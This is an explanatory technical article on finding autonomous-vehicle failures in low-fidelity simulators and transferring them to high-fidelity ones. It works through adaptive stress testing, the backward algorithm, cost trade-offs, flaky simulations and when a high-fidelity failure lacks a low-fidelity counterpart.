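# Failures that low-fidelity simulation cannot represent, and the limits of transfer to high fidelity

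## Low- and high-fidelity simulation, and what counts as a failure

Simulation-based testing runs an autonomous system, such as the software that drives a car, inside a computer model of its surroundings to find out where it fails. The models range from a flat map with moving rectangles to a three-dimensional city with simulated tyres, brakes and laser scanners. Engineers call the simpler models low-fidelity (lofi) and the more detailed ones high-fidelity (hifi). Some engineers look for failures in the lofi simulator, which is fast, and then try to reproduce them in the hifi simulator, which they trust more. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) developed one such method in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*. They hoped that most hifi failures also occur in lofi, but added that some may have no close analogue there.

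Road testing alone is a poor way to find rare failures. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). This is because, if deaths occur at random, on average once every D miles, the probability of driving N miles without one is e^(−N/D). That probability falls to 5% when N is about three times D.

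*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that the fleets of the day would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances. That estimate is now dated, because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 200 million miles by August 2026 (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026), and Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in October (Sina Auto, *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里*, 2026). But Kalra and Paddock wanted evidence before release, and Waymo drove most of these miles after it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) adds that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures the testers are looking for.

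### A car, a pedestrian and a requirement

One scene from Koren and colleagues serves as an example throughout. A car drives at 11.2 m/s (25 mph) towards a crosswalk 55 m away. A pedestrian stands at the edge of the street, 1.9 m from the centre of the car's lane, and starts across at 1.0 m/s. If neither changes speed, the pedestrian passes the centre of the lane after 1.9 seconds, and the car reaches the crosswalk after 4.9 seconds, when the pedestrian is 3 m past the centre. A collision requires something more, such as the pedestrian hesitating in the lane or measurement noise giving the car the wrong position for the pedestrian.

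The *system under test* is the software or machine whose failures the engineers are trying to find. Here it is a simple driving rule that sets the car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to whatever is in front. A *scenario* is everything that determines one simulated run: the starting positions and speeds, and disturbances such as changes in the pedestrian's pace and errors in sensor readings.

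A *requirement* is a condition that the run must satisfy, and a *failure* is a run that breaks it, whether or not the car crashes. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested emergency braking for a crossing pedestrian and counted a failure whenever the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian while still moving. For a lane-change planner, it counted a failure whenever the car came within 0.5 m of another vehicle or ended more than 2 m from the goal. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) used a longer list that included running red lights and driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic. If engineers relax the pedestrian threshold from 1 m to 0.5 m, some failures become passes even though the car behaves the same.

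These definitions allow too many scenarios for anyone to try them all. Sorokin and colleagues varied only three numbers in their braking tests: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. A hundred values of each would make a million scenarios. At about 30 seconds per high-fidelity test, running them all would occupy one machine for nearly a year. Their lane-change tests had ten variables and took 320 seconds each in high fidelity, so ten values per variable would mean ten billion runs and roughly 100,000 years. Disturbances increase the number further, since a run of 50 time steps with two choices at each step has about 10^15 versions.

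A guided search needs far fewer runs, but each run still takes time. When Koren and colleagues connected their search method, adaptive stress testing, to NVIDIA's detailed DriveSim simulator, 4,060 simulation steps took ten hours.

The time a low-fidelity simulator saves depends on which high-fidelity simulator it is paired with. Sorokin and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.8 times for emergency braking and 4 times for lane changes. In *MultiDrive*, Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues (2025) ran 78 scenarios in two simulators and recorded mean times of 14 and 182 seconds, a 13-fold difference. None of these speedups makes a ten-variable grid feasible. A low-fidelity simulator allows more attempts for the same money, but this is useful only if the attempts lead to scenarios that fail in the high-fidelity simulator.

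### The parts of a simulator

A driving simulator runs in a loop of short time steps (0.05 seconds by default in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator). At each step, it computes what the car's sensors would register and passes this to the driving software. The software returns throttle, brake and steering commands, and the simulator advances the car and everything around it by one time step. Because each command changes what the sensors register next, an early error can affect the rest of the run.

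Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six parts. Each can take a simple or a detailed form, for example:

| Part | Simple form | Detailed form |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Flat lanes | Three-dimensional road with surfaces, weather and lighting |
| Other actors | Fixed paths and speeds | Road users that react to the car |
| Sensors | Exact positions of all objects | Camera images or laser measurements, with noise |
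| Localization | Exact position of the car | Estimate from satellite and motion sensors |
| Vehicle dynamics | Geometry of motion only | Mass, forces and tyre grip |
| Tested software and its computer | One module, with no delay | All modules, exchanging messages in real time |

The running example is the pair of simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used for emergency braking. Their hifi simulator, CARLA, produces LiDAR data, the distances that a laser scanner would measure, and the driving software has to find the pedestrian in that data. Their lofi simulator gives the software the pedestrian's true position, or "ground truth", so the code that would normally detect the pedestrian has nothing to do and cannot fail.

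The two also move the car differently. CARLA uses rigid-body physics, which gives the car a mass and works out the forces on it. The lofi simulator uses a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as two wheels joined by a rod of length L. In its simplest form, a car at position (x, y) with heading θ, speed v, steering angle δ and acceleration a obeys

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = (v/L) tan δ,  v′ = a,

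where the prime marks the rate of change over time. Mass, tyres and road surface do not appear in the equations. A car that obeys them cannot skid, and it slows exactly as the software commands.

Engineers set the fidelity of each part separately, so a simulator can be detailed in one respect and crude in another. Koren and colleagues built several of their test pairs to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the low-fidelity simulator took steps of 0.5 seconds and the high-fidelity simulator took steps of 0.1 seconds. In another, the low-fidelity simulator rounded every quantity to one decimal place. In a third, it left out the filter that smooths the pedestrian's measured position. A simulation can also include real equipment, such as a physical car computer that processes simulated sensor data. It is therefore hard to tell which failures a "low-fidelity" simulator might miss without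 knowing which parts its makers simplified.

The effect of a simplification also depends on the scenario. In Kaufeld and colleagues' low-fidelity simulator, the car occupies exactly the positions the planning software chose. In their high-fidelity simulator, a controller steers the car along the plan, and the sideways difference between the car's planned and actual positions grew as the bends became sharper.

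### Four outcomes

Suppose the pedestrian steps out when the car is 13 m away and travelling at 11.2 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs v²/2a, or about 10.5 m, to stop. In the lofi simulator, the software receives the pedestrian's position immediately, so the car stops 2.5 m short of the crosswalk and the scenario passes. In the hifi simulator, suppose the software needs half a second of LiDAR data to detect the pedestrian. The car travels 5.6 m in that time, starts braking with 7.4 m left, and reaches the crosswalk at about 6 m/s, so the scenario fails.

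A scenario that engineers run in both simulators has one of four outcomes:

| | Passes in hifi | Fails in hifi |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in lofi** | Agreement on a pass | Missed failure |
| **Fails in lofi** | Spurious failure | Agreement on a failure |

A *spurious failure* wastes engineers' time. They either rerun the scenario in hifi and see it pass, or spend days on a defect that does not exist. A *missed failure* is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to check. If engineers rerun only the lofi failures in hifi, a missed failure looks the same as a pass by a safe car. Sorokin and colleagues also treat missed failures as the worse error, and they send a scenario to the hifi simulator whenever they expect the two simulators to disagree. Lambertenghi and colleagues draw the same contrast between simulation and the road, where the corresponding errors are false alarms and false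 confidence.

### The reference is not the truth

By convention, all four outcomes take the hifi verdict as correct. But a hifi simulator is itself a model, and it differs from the road in ways that may or may not matter for a given test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives an example in which the same lane-keeping software drives the same road in three simulators, failing in two and passing in the third. At least one of those verdicts must be wrong about a real car, and the simulation results alone don't show which.

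Evidence linking simulation results to real driving is patchy. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. Most reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used metrics from more than one family, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A close match between a sensor model and real recordings does not show that the car would pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on the road. When low- and high-fidelity simulations disagree, a "spurious" failure might therefore happen on a real road, and a "missed" one might be an artefact of the high-fidelity simulator.

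Fidelity is also different from visual realism. Lambertenghi and colleagues define fidelity as the accuracy with which a model represents selected properties of its reference, and realism as a broader resemblance. Kaufeld and colleagues saw visual flaws in the road surface of one simulated intersection, but the flaws did not affect how the cars drove. A simulator can also produce beautiful images while modelling the brakes poorly. Appearance matters for fidelity when the system under test steers by camera.

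### When the same run gives different results

Some simulators also give different results when the same test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) separates *accuracy*, the distance between a simulator's average result and a reference value, from *precision*, the spread of its results when nothing in the test changes. Across repeats of identical scenarios in CARLA, which runs on a video-game engine, actors strayed by up to 59 cm from their average paths. The paper treats 1 cm as acceptable, a level reached only when the computer's load stayed at or below 75% and each run ended at the first collision.

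Such variation can make a test *flaky*, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the scenario or the software. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and in 96 of them (43.6%) the number of safety violations varied between runs. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, this happened in 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two experiments used different driving software and different scenarios, so their results can't be used to rank the simulators. The results are consistent with the view in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) that repeatability is harder to achieve as simulators become more realistic.

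The variation between runs comes partly from the simulator and partly from the computer that runs the tested software. Processor cores that share the work may finish in a different order each time. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors, which are often suspected, repeat exactly unless the order of the calculations changes. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the variation in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to the timing of messages between its modules. The planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but its input can differ between live runs. In one scenario the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs and crashed in the other 4.

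That scenario shows how flakiness can be mistaken for a difference in fidelity. If the chance of a crash is 20% and runs are independent, two runs in the *same* simulator will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and ten runs in a row will all pass about 11% of the time. A comparison that runs each scenario once in lofi and once in hifi mixes this noise with real differences between the models. To separate them, engineers have to repeat the runs and compare how often each simulator fails. Deliberate randomness, such as a LiDAR model that drops some points, is easier to handle because a fixed random seed makes the run repeatable.

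A search can sometimes find a hifi failure that lofi misses. In the braking example, if the pedestrian steps out when the car is 10 m away instead of 13 m, the car fails in lofi too, and a search that starts from this failure could well find the one at 13 m. Such a nearby lofi failure is a *counterpart* of the hifi failure. Hifi failures without a counterpart are harder to find, and they raise three questions. Why do they have no counterpart? Do they come only from small mismatches between the two models, like the half-second delay, that grow over the course of a run? And what evidence would justify engineers in relying on lofi failures to find hifi ones?

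## How a low-fidelity failure is turned into a high-fidelity one

Looking for high-fidelity failures near low-fidelity ones goes back to the 2021 study by Koren and colleagues. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) could name no other study that combined simulators of different fidelity to search for safety failures.

The method first uses adaptive stress testing to find a failure in the low-fidelity simulator. The backward algorithm, originally developed to play a video game, then adapts that failure until the driverless car fails in the high-fidelity simulator too. In the thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, Koren (2021) says the purpose is to reduce the number of high-fidelity runs, making large-scale testing in detailed simulators practical.

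### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains an adversary to make the system under test fail. The adversary controls the disturbances, not the system itself, and learns from many simulated runs which ones lead to failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. They searched for the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide despite the warnings, and reported their findings to the system's developers.

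The adversary's task is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. At the crosswalk, the state is the position and speed of the car and the pedestrian. An action is the set of disturbances for the next time step. The simulator supplies the rule by computing how the car responds and where everything ends up. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

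*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) introduced the crosswalk test. At every step, the adversary picks six numbers for each pedestrian: two for acceleration (along and across the road), two for the error in measured position, and two for the error in measured velocity. Each number has a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on zero, so on average the pedestrian keeps a steady speed and direction and the sensors are right. Large disturbances are much less likely than small ones.

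The simulator must accept commands to reset, to advance one step with given disturbances, and to report whether the run is over. After each step, it returns the probability of the disturbances and whether a failure has occurred. The adversary does not need access to the driving software's code.

If a is the action, s the state and T the time limit, the reward at each step is

- 0, if the run has reached a failure;
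- −∞, if time T has run out without a failure;
- log P(a | s), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbances, at every other step.

The adversary tries to maximize the sum of these rewards. For a run that ends in a failure, the sum is log P(a₀ | s₀) + log P(a₁ | s₁) + …, which equals the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and that product is the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the failure with the largest sum is also the most probable failure. A run that reaches the time limit without a failure scores −∞, so even a very improbable failure scores higher.

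Suppose the car hits the pedestrian if the pedestrian hesitates at three successive steps, each with probability 0.1. It also hits the pedestrian if the sensors give a badly wrong position at two successive steps, each with probability 0.01. Ignoring the other steps, the hesitation scores 3 × log 0.1 = −6.9 and the sensor errors score 2 × log 0.01 = −9.2. The adversary prefers the hesitation, which is ten times as probable (0.001 against 0.0001).

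Probability matters because some failure is nearly always possible. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Engineers learn little from such a crash if it is extremely improbable. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the search for the most likely failure from *falsification*, which accepts any failure, and from estimating the total probability that the system fails.

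Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that no other failure can be more probable than the most likely one. This limit applies to each failure separately, not to their combined probability. For example, a thousand different failures that are each a tenth as probable as the most likely one are together a hundred times as probable as it is.

### The reward that engineers actually use

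A reward of −∞ for every miss gives the adversary nothing to learn from, because a run where the car misses the pedestrian by 20 cm scores the same as one where it misses by 20 m. The 2019 crosswalk study replaced it with −10,000 minus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, so the adversary learns to bring the two closer together before it has caused a collision.

The study also replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single quantity, M is the number of standard deviations from the average. This does not always rank failures correctly. For example, one collision might need a single disturbance of four standard deviations, while another needs four disturbances of one standard deviation each, with all other disturbances average. Under a bell curve, the four small disturbances are about 400 times as probable as the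 single large one. Yet they score −2.8 in total and the large one scores −1.6, so the adversary is rewarded more for the large one. The "most likely failure" that AST reports is therefore an approximation even with only one simulator.

The adversary is usually a neural network. In each round of training, or *epoch*, it generates disturbances for a batch of runs, and the training algorithm adjusts it to produce those that led to high rewards more often. This can go wrong when failures are rare, because a well-made car fails only after a series of improbable disturbances, while the reward at each step favours probable ones. The network may then learn to avoid unusual disturbances and never cause a failure.

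In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) changed a crosswalk scenario by moving the pedestrian's starting point from 4 m to 6 m away and removing the part of the reward that depends on distance. A neural-network adversary that had easily found collisions before the change found none in 100 rounds of training. Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the disturbances it has tried, still found collisions with 50 time steps but failed when they halved the length of each step and doubled the number of steps to 100.

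### The backward algorithm

A long chain of precise actions is hard to discover by chance and much easier to learn by starting near the end. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates this with a walk along a cliff. The player has two choices at each of N positions, and the wrong one leads over the edge. The only reward is at the far end. A player who chooses at random needs about 2^N steps to reach it, or roughly a million for N = 20.

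If the player has a recording of one successful walk, training can start one position before the end, where a single correct choice earns the reward. Once the player has learned that choice, training starts two positions before the end, then three, and so on. The player needs on the order of N steps to learn the right choice at each of the N positions, so the total number of steps grows as N², or about 400 for N = 20.

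Salimans and Chen used this *backward algorithm* on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Their network first started one jump away from the first key, later halfway up the ladder below it, and eventually at the beginning of the game. They moved the start back whenever at least 20% of the runs matched the recorded score from that point on. The recording scored 71,500 points and the trained network scored 74,500. The network could beat the recording because it was rewarded for the game's score, not for copying the recorded moves.

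In AST, the recording is a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer first used the algorithm inside a single simulator, where it turned the collisions they had already found into more probable ones. In the 2021 study, Koren and colleagues took the recording from one simulator and trained the network in another:

1. Run AST in the lofi simulator until the car fails, and record the whole run.
2. Start the hifi simulator from a point near the end of that run.
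3. Let the network choose the remaining disturbances, and train it with the AST reward.
4. Move the starting point earlier and train again.
5. Continue until the starting point reaches the beginning of the run.

At the end the network chooses every disturbance itself, and any failure it causes is a hifi failure from start to finish.

Suppose the car hits a hesitating pedestrian after 5 seconds in lofi. In hifi, the same disturbances bring the car to the crosswalk slightly later, and the pedestrian escapes by half a metre. If the network starts at 4.5 seconds, it has only half a second to close that gap, perhaps by slowing the pedestrian sharply. It has time to close the gap with smaller and more probable changes if it starts at 3 seconds. The hifi failure can therefore differ from the lofi failure that led to it, so a counterpart only has to be close and need not itself fail in hifi.

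The high-fidelity simulator must reach an intermediate state before a run can start from it. Koren and Kochenderfer replayed the recorded disturbances from the beginning, which needs no access to the simulator's internal state but works only if the same disturbances always produce the same run. The AST Toolbox, an open-source package that grew out of the thesis, loads a saved state instead (AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.backward_algorithm*).

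In a detailed simulator, both replay and saved states can be unavailable as ways to return to a situation. Where repeated runs diverge, as they can in CARLA, a replay may not lead back to the same situation. Saved states are a problem when a simulator combines parts from several companies that conceal how their parts work. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, faced this problem when they used AST on a ship's collision-avoidance system. They gave the adversary a network with a memory, so that it could use earlier events in the run to infer some of what it could not observe.

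### What to do when the lofi failure leads nowhere

Salimans and Chen moved the starting point only after the network had succeeded often enough. That is reasonable when the recording comes from the same game, because success is known to be possible. But a low-fidelity failure may be spurious, with no high-fidelity failure near it, and training could then stay at the first starting point forever. Koren and colleagues made two changes to prevent this.

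They limited the number of epochs at each starting point. At the limit, the starting point moves back even if the car has not failed. Koren and Kochenderfer had introduced such a limit in 2020 to keep the total computing time predictable. The AST Toolbox allows ten epochs by default, so a recording of 50 steps takes at most 500 epochs.

They also reject a low-fidelity failure as spurious if the starting point moves back five times in a row without the network finding a failure. With a limit of ten epochs per starting point, such a candidate takes 50 epochs instead of 500.

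The limit on epochs and the rejection rule have opposing effects. Suppose the hifi car brakes earlier than the lofi car and has already stopped by the last second of the recorded run. No disturbance in that last second can cause a collision, but one three seconds earlier might. The limit on epochs lets the search move on towards that point, but the rejection rule may end the search first, particularly if the time steps are short, since five moves of 0.1 seconds cover only half a second. A rejection therefore means that a certain amount of training found no failure, but one may still exist nearby.

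None of the case studies shows the rule at work, because the lofi failure led to a hifi failure in each. The rule could matter a great deal in practice. When Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in two simulators, only 6.5% of one driving system's lofi failures also failed in hifi, and 9.3% of another's. At those rates, engineers who replayed lofi failures would need about 15 of them for each hifi failure with the first system and about 11 with the second. The backward algorithm should do better than a replay because it can change the disturbances, but how much better depends on how many spurious failures have a real one close by, which can't be estimated from the five successes of Koren and colleagues.

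### Five pairs of simulators

Koren and colleagues tested the method on five pairs of simulators and counted the high-fidelity simulation steps needed to find a failure. For four pairs, they also ran AST in the high-fidelity simulator alone. For three pairs, they tried two versions of the backward algorithm, one starting with a new network and the other with the network AST had trained in the low-fidelity simulator.

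| What differed | Hifi steps with the backward algorithm | Hifi steps with direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Time step (0.5 s in lofi, 0.1 s in hifi) | 15,230 (loaded network) or 19,760 (new network) | 44,800 |
| Rounding of every quantity to one decimal place in lofi | 2,840 (loaded) or 13,320 (new) | 46,800 |
| No filter in lofi to smooth the pedestrian's measured position | 2,750 (loaded) or 18,600 (new) | 44,800 |
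| Perception of the pedestrian through simulated LiDAR in hifi | 6,330 | 135,000 |
| NVIDIA's DriveSim as the hifi simulator | 4,060 (10 hours) | not run |

The backward algorithm needed fewer hifi steps than the direct search in all four comparisons. With a new network, it needed 28% to 44% as many in the first three pairs. Loading the lofi network cut this to about 6% for rounding and for the missing filter, but only to 34% for the time step, possibly because a network trained on half-second steps learned to make one decision where the hifi simulator requires five, so less of its training carries over.

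The largest reduction in steps came with LiDAR, where the backward algorithm needed less than 5% of the 135,000 steps that the direct search took. The direct search also took far more steps here than in the other pairs. The reduction is encouraging for the method because perception is one of the parts that a simple simulator is most likely to leave out.

DriveSim was the only commercial-grade hifi simulator of the five, and the study presents that test as a proof of concept. Each step took nearly 9 seconds. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours, and one of 135,000 steps would take about two weeks. The study ran no direct search in DriveSim for comparison, so it is unknown how many steps, if any, the lofi failure saved there.

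### How cheap a lofi step has to be

The counts in the table leave out the work in the lofi simulator. For the pair with the missing filter, AST needed 112,000 lofi steps to produce the recorded failure, which is more than twice the length of the direct hifi search. If a lofi step costs a fraction c of a hifi step, the method with a loaded network saves money only when

112,000c + 2,750 < 44,800,

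which means that c must be below about 0.375. A lofi step must therefore be at least 2.7 times as fast as a hifi step. With a new network, the 18,600 hifi steps lower the limit to about 0.23, and a lofi step must be at least 4.3 times as fast.

Real pairs of simulators fall on both sides of these limits. If a low-fidelity step were only 1.8 times as fast as a high-fidelity step, as in the emergency-braking tests of Sorokin and colleagues, the search with a loaded network would take 45% longer than a direct search. At the factor of 4 from their lane-change tests, it would take 31% less time. With a new network, the search would take slightly longer than a direct one even at a factor of 4. At Kaufeld and colleagues' factor of 13, the search with a loaded network would take about 75% less time.

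Rounding numbers or leaving out a small filter hardly makes a simulator faster, so the first three pairs probably didn't save computing time in this way. The method does save time with a simulator like DriveSim. If a lofi step takes a hundredth of a second, 112,000 of them take about 19 minutes, which is very little compared with a 10-hour hifi search.

### What five successes can show

Each setting was run only once, so there is no measure of spread. Searches of this kind depend heavily on chance. When Sorokin and colleagues ran the same three-hour high-fidelity search for braking failures six times, the number found ranged from 32 to 150. Chance could easily explain the difference between 15,230 and 19,760 steps, but it is much harder to explain the difference between 6,330 and 135,000 that way. All the comparisons also differ in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation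 overall.

The car was also easy to make fail. Its driving rule, which the 2019 crosswalk study had adapted from the Intelligent Driver Model, treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a car to follow and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it is "not a safe model", and that they wanted to test AST, not build a good driver. Failures that stem from such a rule should transfer well, because the car will ignore people on the kerb in both a crude simulator and a detailed one. A mature driving system has few failures of that sort left, and more of the rest may depend on details that the low-fidelity simulator omits.

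The most serious limit is that the experiments do not measure how many kinds of hifi failure have no counterpart in lofi. Every backward search began with a lofi failure and succeeded when it found one hifi failure. If a car had 100 distinct kinds of hifi failure and 60 had a lofi counterpart, the method could start from any of those 60 and succeed every time, with a fraction of the computation a direct search needs. The other 40 would not appear in the results, and the table would look the same if there were 5 or 90 of them.

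The study shows that a lofi failure can lead to a hifi failure across several kinds of mismatch, usually with many fewer hifi steps than a direct search. It does not show what proportion of hifi failures the method can reach. Measuring that would require a list of hifi failures found without the lofi simulator. The direct searches did not use that simulator, but they were run to compare the number of hifi steps and did not produce such a list.

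Koren and colleagues concede that a search that starts from lofi failures is biased against hifi failures with no close analogue in lofi. They accept this bias to reduce computation, since AST needs many simulations and each one is computationally demanding in a detailed simulator. This trade-off is sensible for engineers who want examples of failures to fix, because every failure the method returns has occurred in the hifi simulator. It is less suitable for anyone who wants to conclude that the car is safe, or to estimate how often it fails, because those conclusions depend on the failures the method missed.

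Later work has tried to reduce the dependence on the lofi simulator. Beard and Baheri object that information in the 2021 method flows only from lofi to hifi. Their algorithm moves back and forth between the two and uses what it learns in hifi to correct its model of lofi. At the end, it checks every failure against the hifi model and discards those that could not happen there. They tested it on a 4 × 4 grid in which an adversary tries to intercept a moving agent. The hifi version contains puddles, where each attempt to move succeeds only 20% of the time, and the lofi version does not account for them. In 25 trials, the algorithm at first found about six times as many failures per sample as a search in hifi alone, but the advantage disappeared as both searches converged.

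*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) likewise lets the search choose the simulator for each test. This search found failures about as well as a search in a single simulator, with much less computation. Neither result shows how many high-fidelity failures lack a low-fidelity counterpart.

A search for such failures is possible in principle. Lee and colleagues had already described *differential* AST, which runs two simulations in parallel and rewards the adversary when one system fails and the other does not. They used it to find encounters in which ACAS X failed and the older collision-avoidance system, TCAS, did not. If the two simulations instead ran the same car, one in lofi and one in hifi, the adversary would search for missed failures. But it would need a hifi step for every disturbance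 it tried, and Koren and colleagues set out to avoid that much hifi simulation.

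## What it means for a failure to have no low-fidelity counterpart

To list the high-fidelity failures that have no low-fidelity counterpart, engineers must decide how close a low-fidelity failure has to be to count as a counterpart. That decision depends on choices they often leave unstated, and the same high-fidelity failure can have a counterpart under some choices but not others.

### The scenario map

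A hifi scenario has two parts, which can be written as (x, z). The *shared variables* x exist in both simulators, such as the car's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. The *omitted variables* z affect the hifi run but do not exist in lofi, such as the noise in the LiDAR readings. The *scenario map* m keeps the shared variables and drops the others:

m(x, z) = x.

Beard and Baheri used a map of this kind to match states in one simulator with states in another. They also needed a limit on how much the two simulators could differ, which they let the user choose. They measured this difference by comparing the total reward an adversary could expect from matching states. In their experiment they set the limit at 1,250, which is generous given that the adversary's reward for causing a failure was 50.

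Many high-fidelity scenarios map to a single low-fidelity scenario. In the LiDAR simulator of Koren and colleagues, the adversary chose one noise value at every time step. With only ten possible values and 50 steps, 10^50 high-fidelity scenarios would map to the same low-fidelity scenario, and the low-fidelity simulator would give the same result for all of them.

Going from lofi to hifi means filling in the missing values. Koren and colleagues set the LiDAR noise to zero when they replayed their lofi failure in hifi. For the pair of simulators with different time steps, they repeated each half-second lofi action as five 0.1-second hifi actions. The map from hifi to lofi can't just reverse this, because it has to combine five different actions into one, for example by averaging them. Averaging turns a pedestrian who lurches forward and back within half a second into one who walks steadily.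 Movement finer than the lofi time step is therefore also an omitted variable, even though both simulators model the pedestrian's movement.

### Closeness, range and budget

With the map in place, a lofi scenario u is a counterpart of a hifi failure h if

- u fails in lofi;
- u lies within the range of scenarios that the engineers permit;
- the distance between u and m(h) is at most r;
- a search that starts from u reaches h, or a failure with the same cause, within a budget of B hifi steps.

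In the braking example, whether a missed failure has a counterpart depends on r. The lofi car stops in 10.5 m, and the hifi car, with its half-second delay, needs 16.1 m, so every scenario between those distances is a missed failure. If r is 3 m, only the failures up to 13.5 m have a counterpart. If r is 6 m, they all have one. If r is zero, none of them does, and if r is large enough, any lofi failure is within r of every scenario.

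Distance also depends on how engineers weigh one variable against another. For the hifi failure at 16 m, the lofi car fails if the pedestrian steps out 5.5 m closer, or if the pedestrian still steps out at 16 m but the car drives 2.7 m/s faster. One way to compare metres with metres per second is to divide each change by the standard deviation of its variable. If the standard deviations are 5 m for the pedestrian's distance and 1 m/s for the car's speed, the first lofi failure is 1.1 standard deviations away and the second is 2.7. If they are 2 m and 2 m/s, the second failure is closer, at 1.3 standard deviations compared with 2.8 for the first.

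The range of scenarios that a search permits can exclude every low-fidelity counterpart. Suppose engineers test only cars driving at up to 12 m/s and pedestrians who step out at least 13 m ahead. The lofi car never needs more than 12 m to stop, so it passes every test, while the hifi car needs 18 m to stop from 12 m/s and fails many of them. Such limits are normal because every search needs bounds. The lane-change tests of Sorokin and colleagues, for instance, included two to four other vehicles with top speeds between 15 and 20 m/s.

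The same lofi failure can be a counterpart for one search and not for another, even when neither simulator changes. In several cases outside their published comparisons, Koren and colleagues saw a hifi search find no failure when it began with the network trained in lofi, but succeed when they restarted it with a new network. They suspect that the trained network had settled on a narrow set of disturbances and no longer explored enough.

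A statement that a failure "has no counterpart" is therefore incomplete without the measure of distance, the value of r, the permitted range and the search budget. Some failures lack a counterpart under almost any reasonable choice, and others only under a strict one. They fall roughly into four cases:

| Case | In the lofi simulator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced | The matching scenario passes, but a neighbouring one fails | A collision happens between two time steps |
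| Too rare | A failure exists, but only at a much lower probability or outside the permitted range | The car fails only at speeds that the engineers excluded |
| Mechanism absent | Engineers can write the scenario down, but nothing can make it fail | A car skids in hifi, and lofi has no tyres |
| Inexpressible | The scenario is identical to a harmless one | The pedestrian wears a dark coat, and lofi has no coats |

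### Displaced: a collision between two time steps

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane at the crosswalk, and measurement noise keeps the car from braking. The car is 4.5 m long and the pedestrian is 0.5 m wide, so the two overlap while the car travels 5 m, which takes about 0.45 seconds at 11.2 m/s.

A simulator that checks for collisions every 0.5 seconds moves the car 5.6 m between checks. The car overlaps the pedestrian for only 5.0 m of travel, so the whole overlap can fall between two checks. If every alignment of the checks with the pedestrian is equally likely, the chance of this is (5.6 − 5.0)/5.6, or about 11%.

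The crosswalk simulator used in the case studies of Koren and colleagues can miss collisions in this way if its time step is long. According to the AST Toolbox documentation for `ast_toolbox.simulators.example_av_simulator.toy_av_simulator`, the simulator checks only the current positions. It counts a collision if the pedestrian is less than 2.5 m from the car along the road and less than 1.4 m from it across the road.

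If the car starts 53.2 m from the pedestrian, it is 2.8 m short of the pedestrian after 4.5 seconds and 2.8 m past after 5 seconds. Neither position is within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, so the low-fidelity run passes even though the car has driven through a person. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car moves only 1.12 m between checks, so it is within 2.5 m of the pedestrian for at least four checks and the run fails.

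If the car starts 0.4 m closer, at 52.8 m, it is 2.4 m from the pedestrian at the 4.5-second lofi check, which counts as a collision. The starting positions that lofi misses form gaps only 0.6 m wide, so a lofi failure is never more than about 0.3 m away. The failure still occurs in lofi at a slightly different starting position, and a search that varies the position even slightly will find it.

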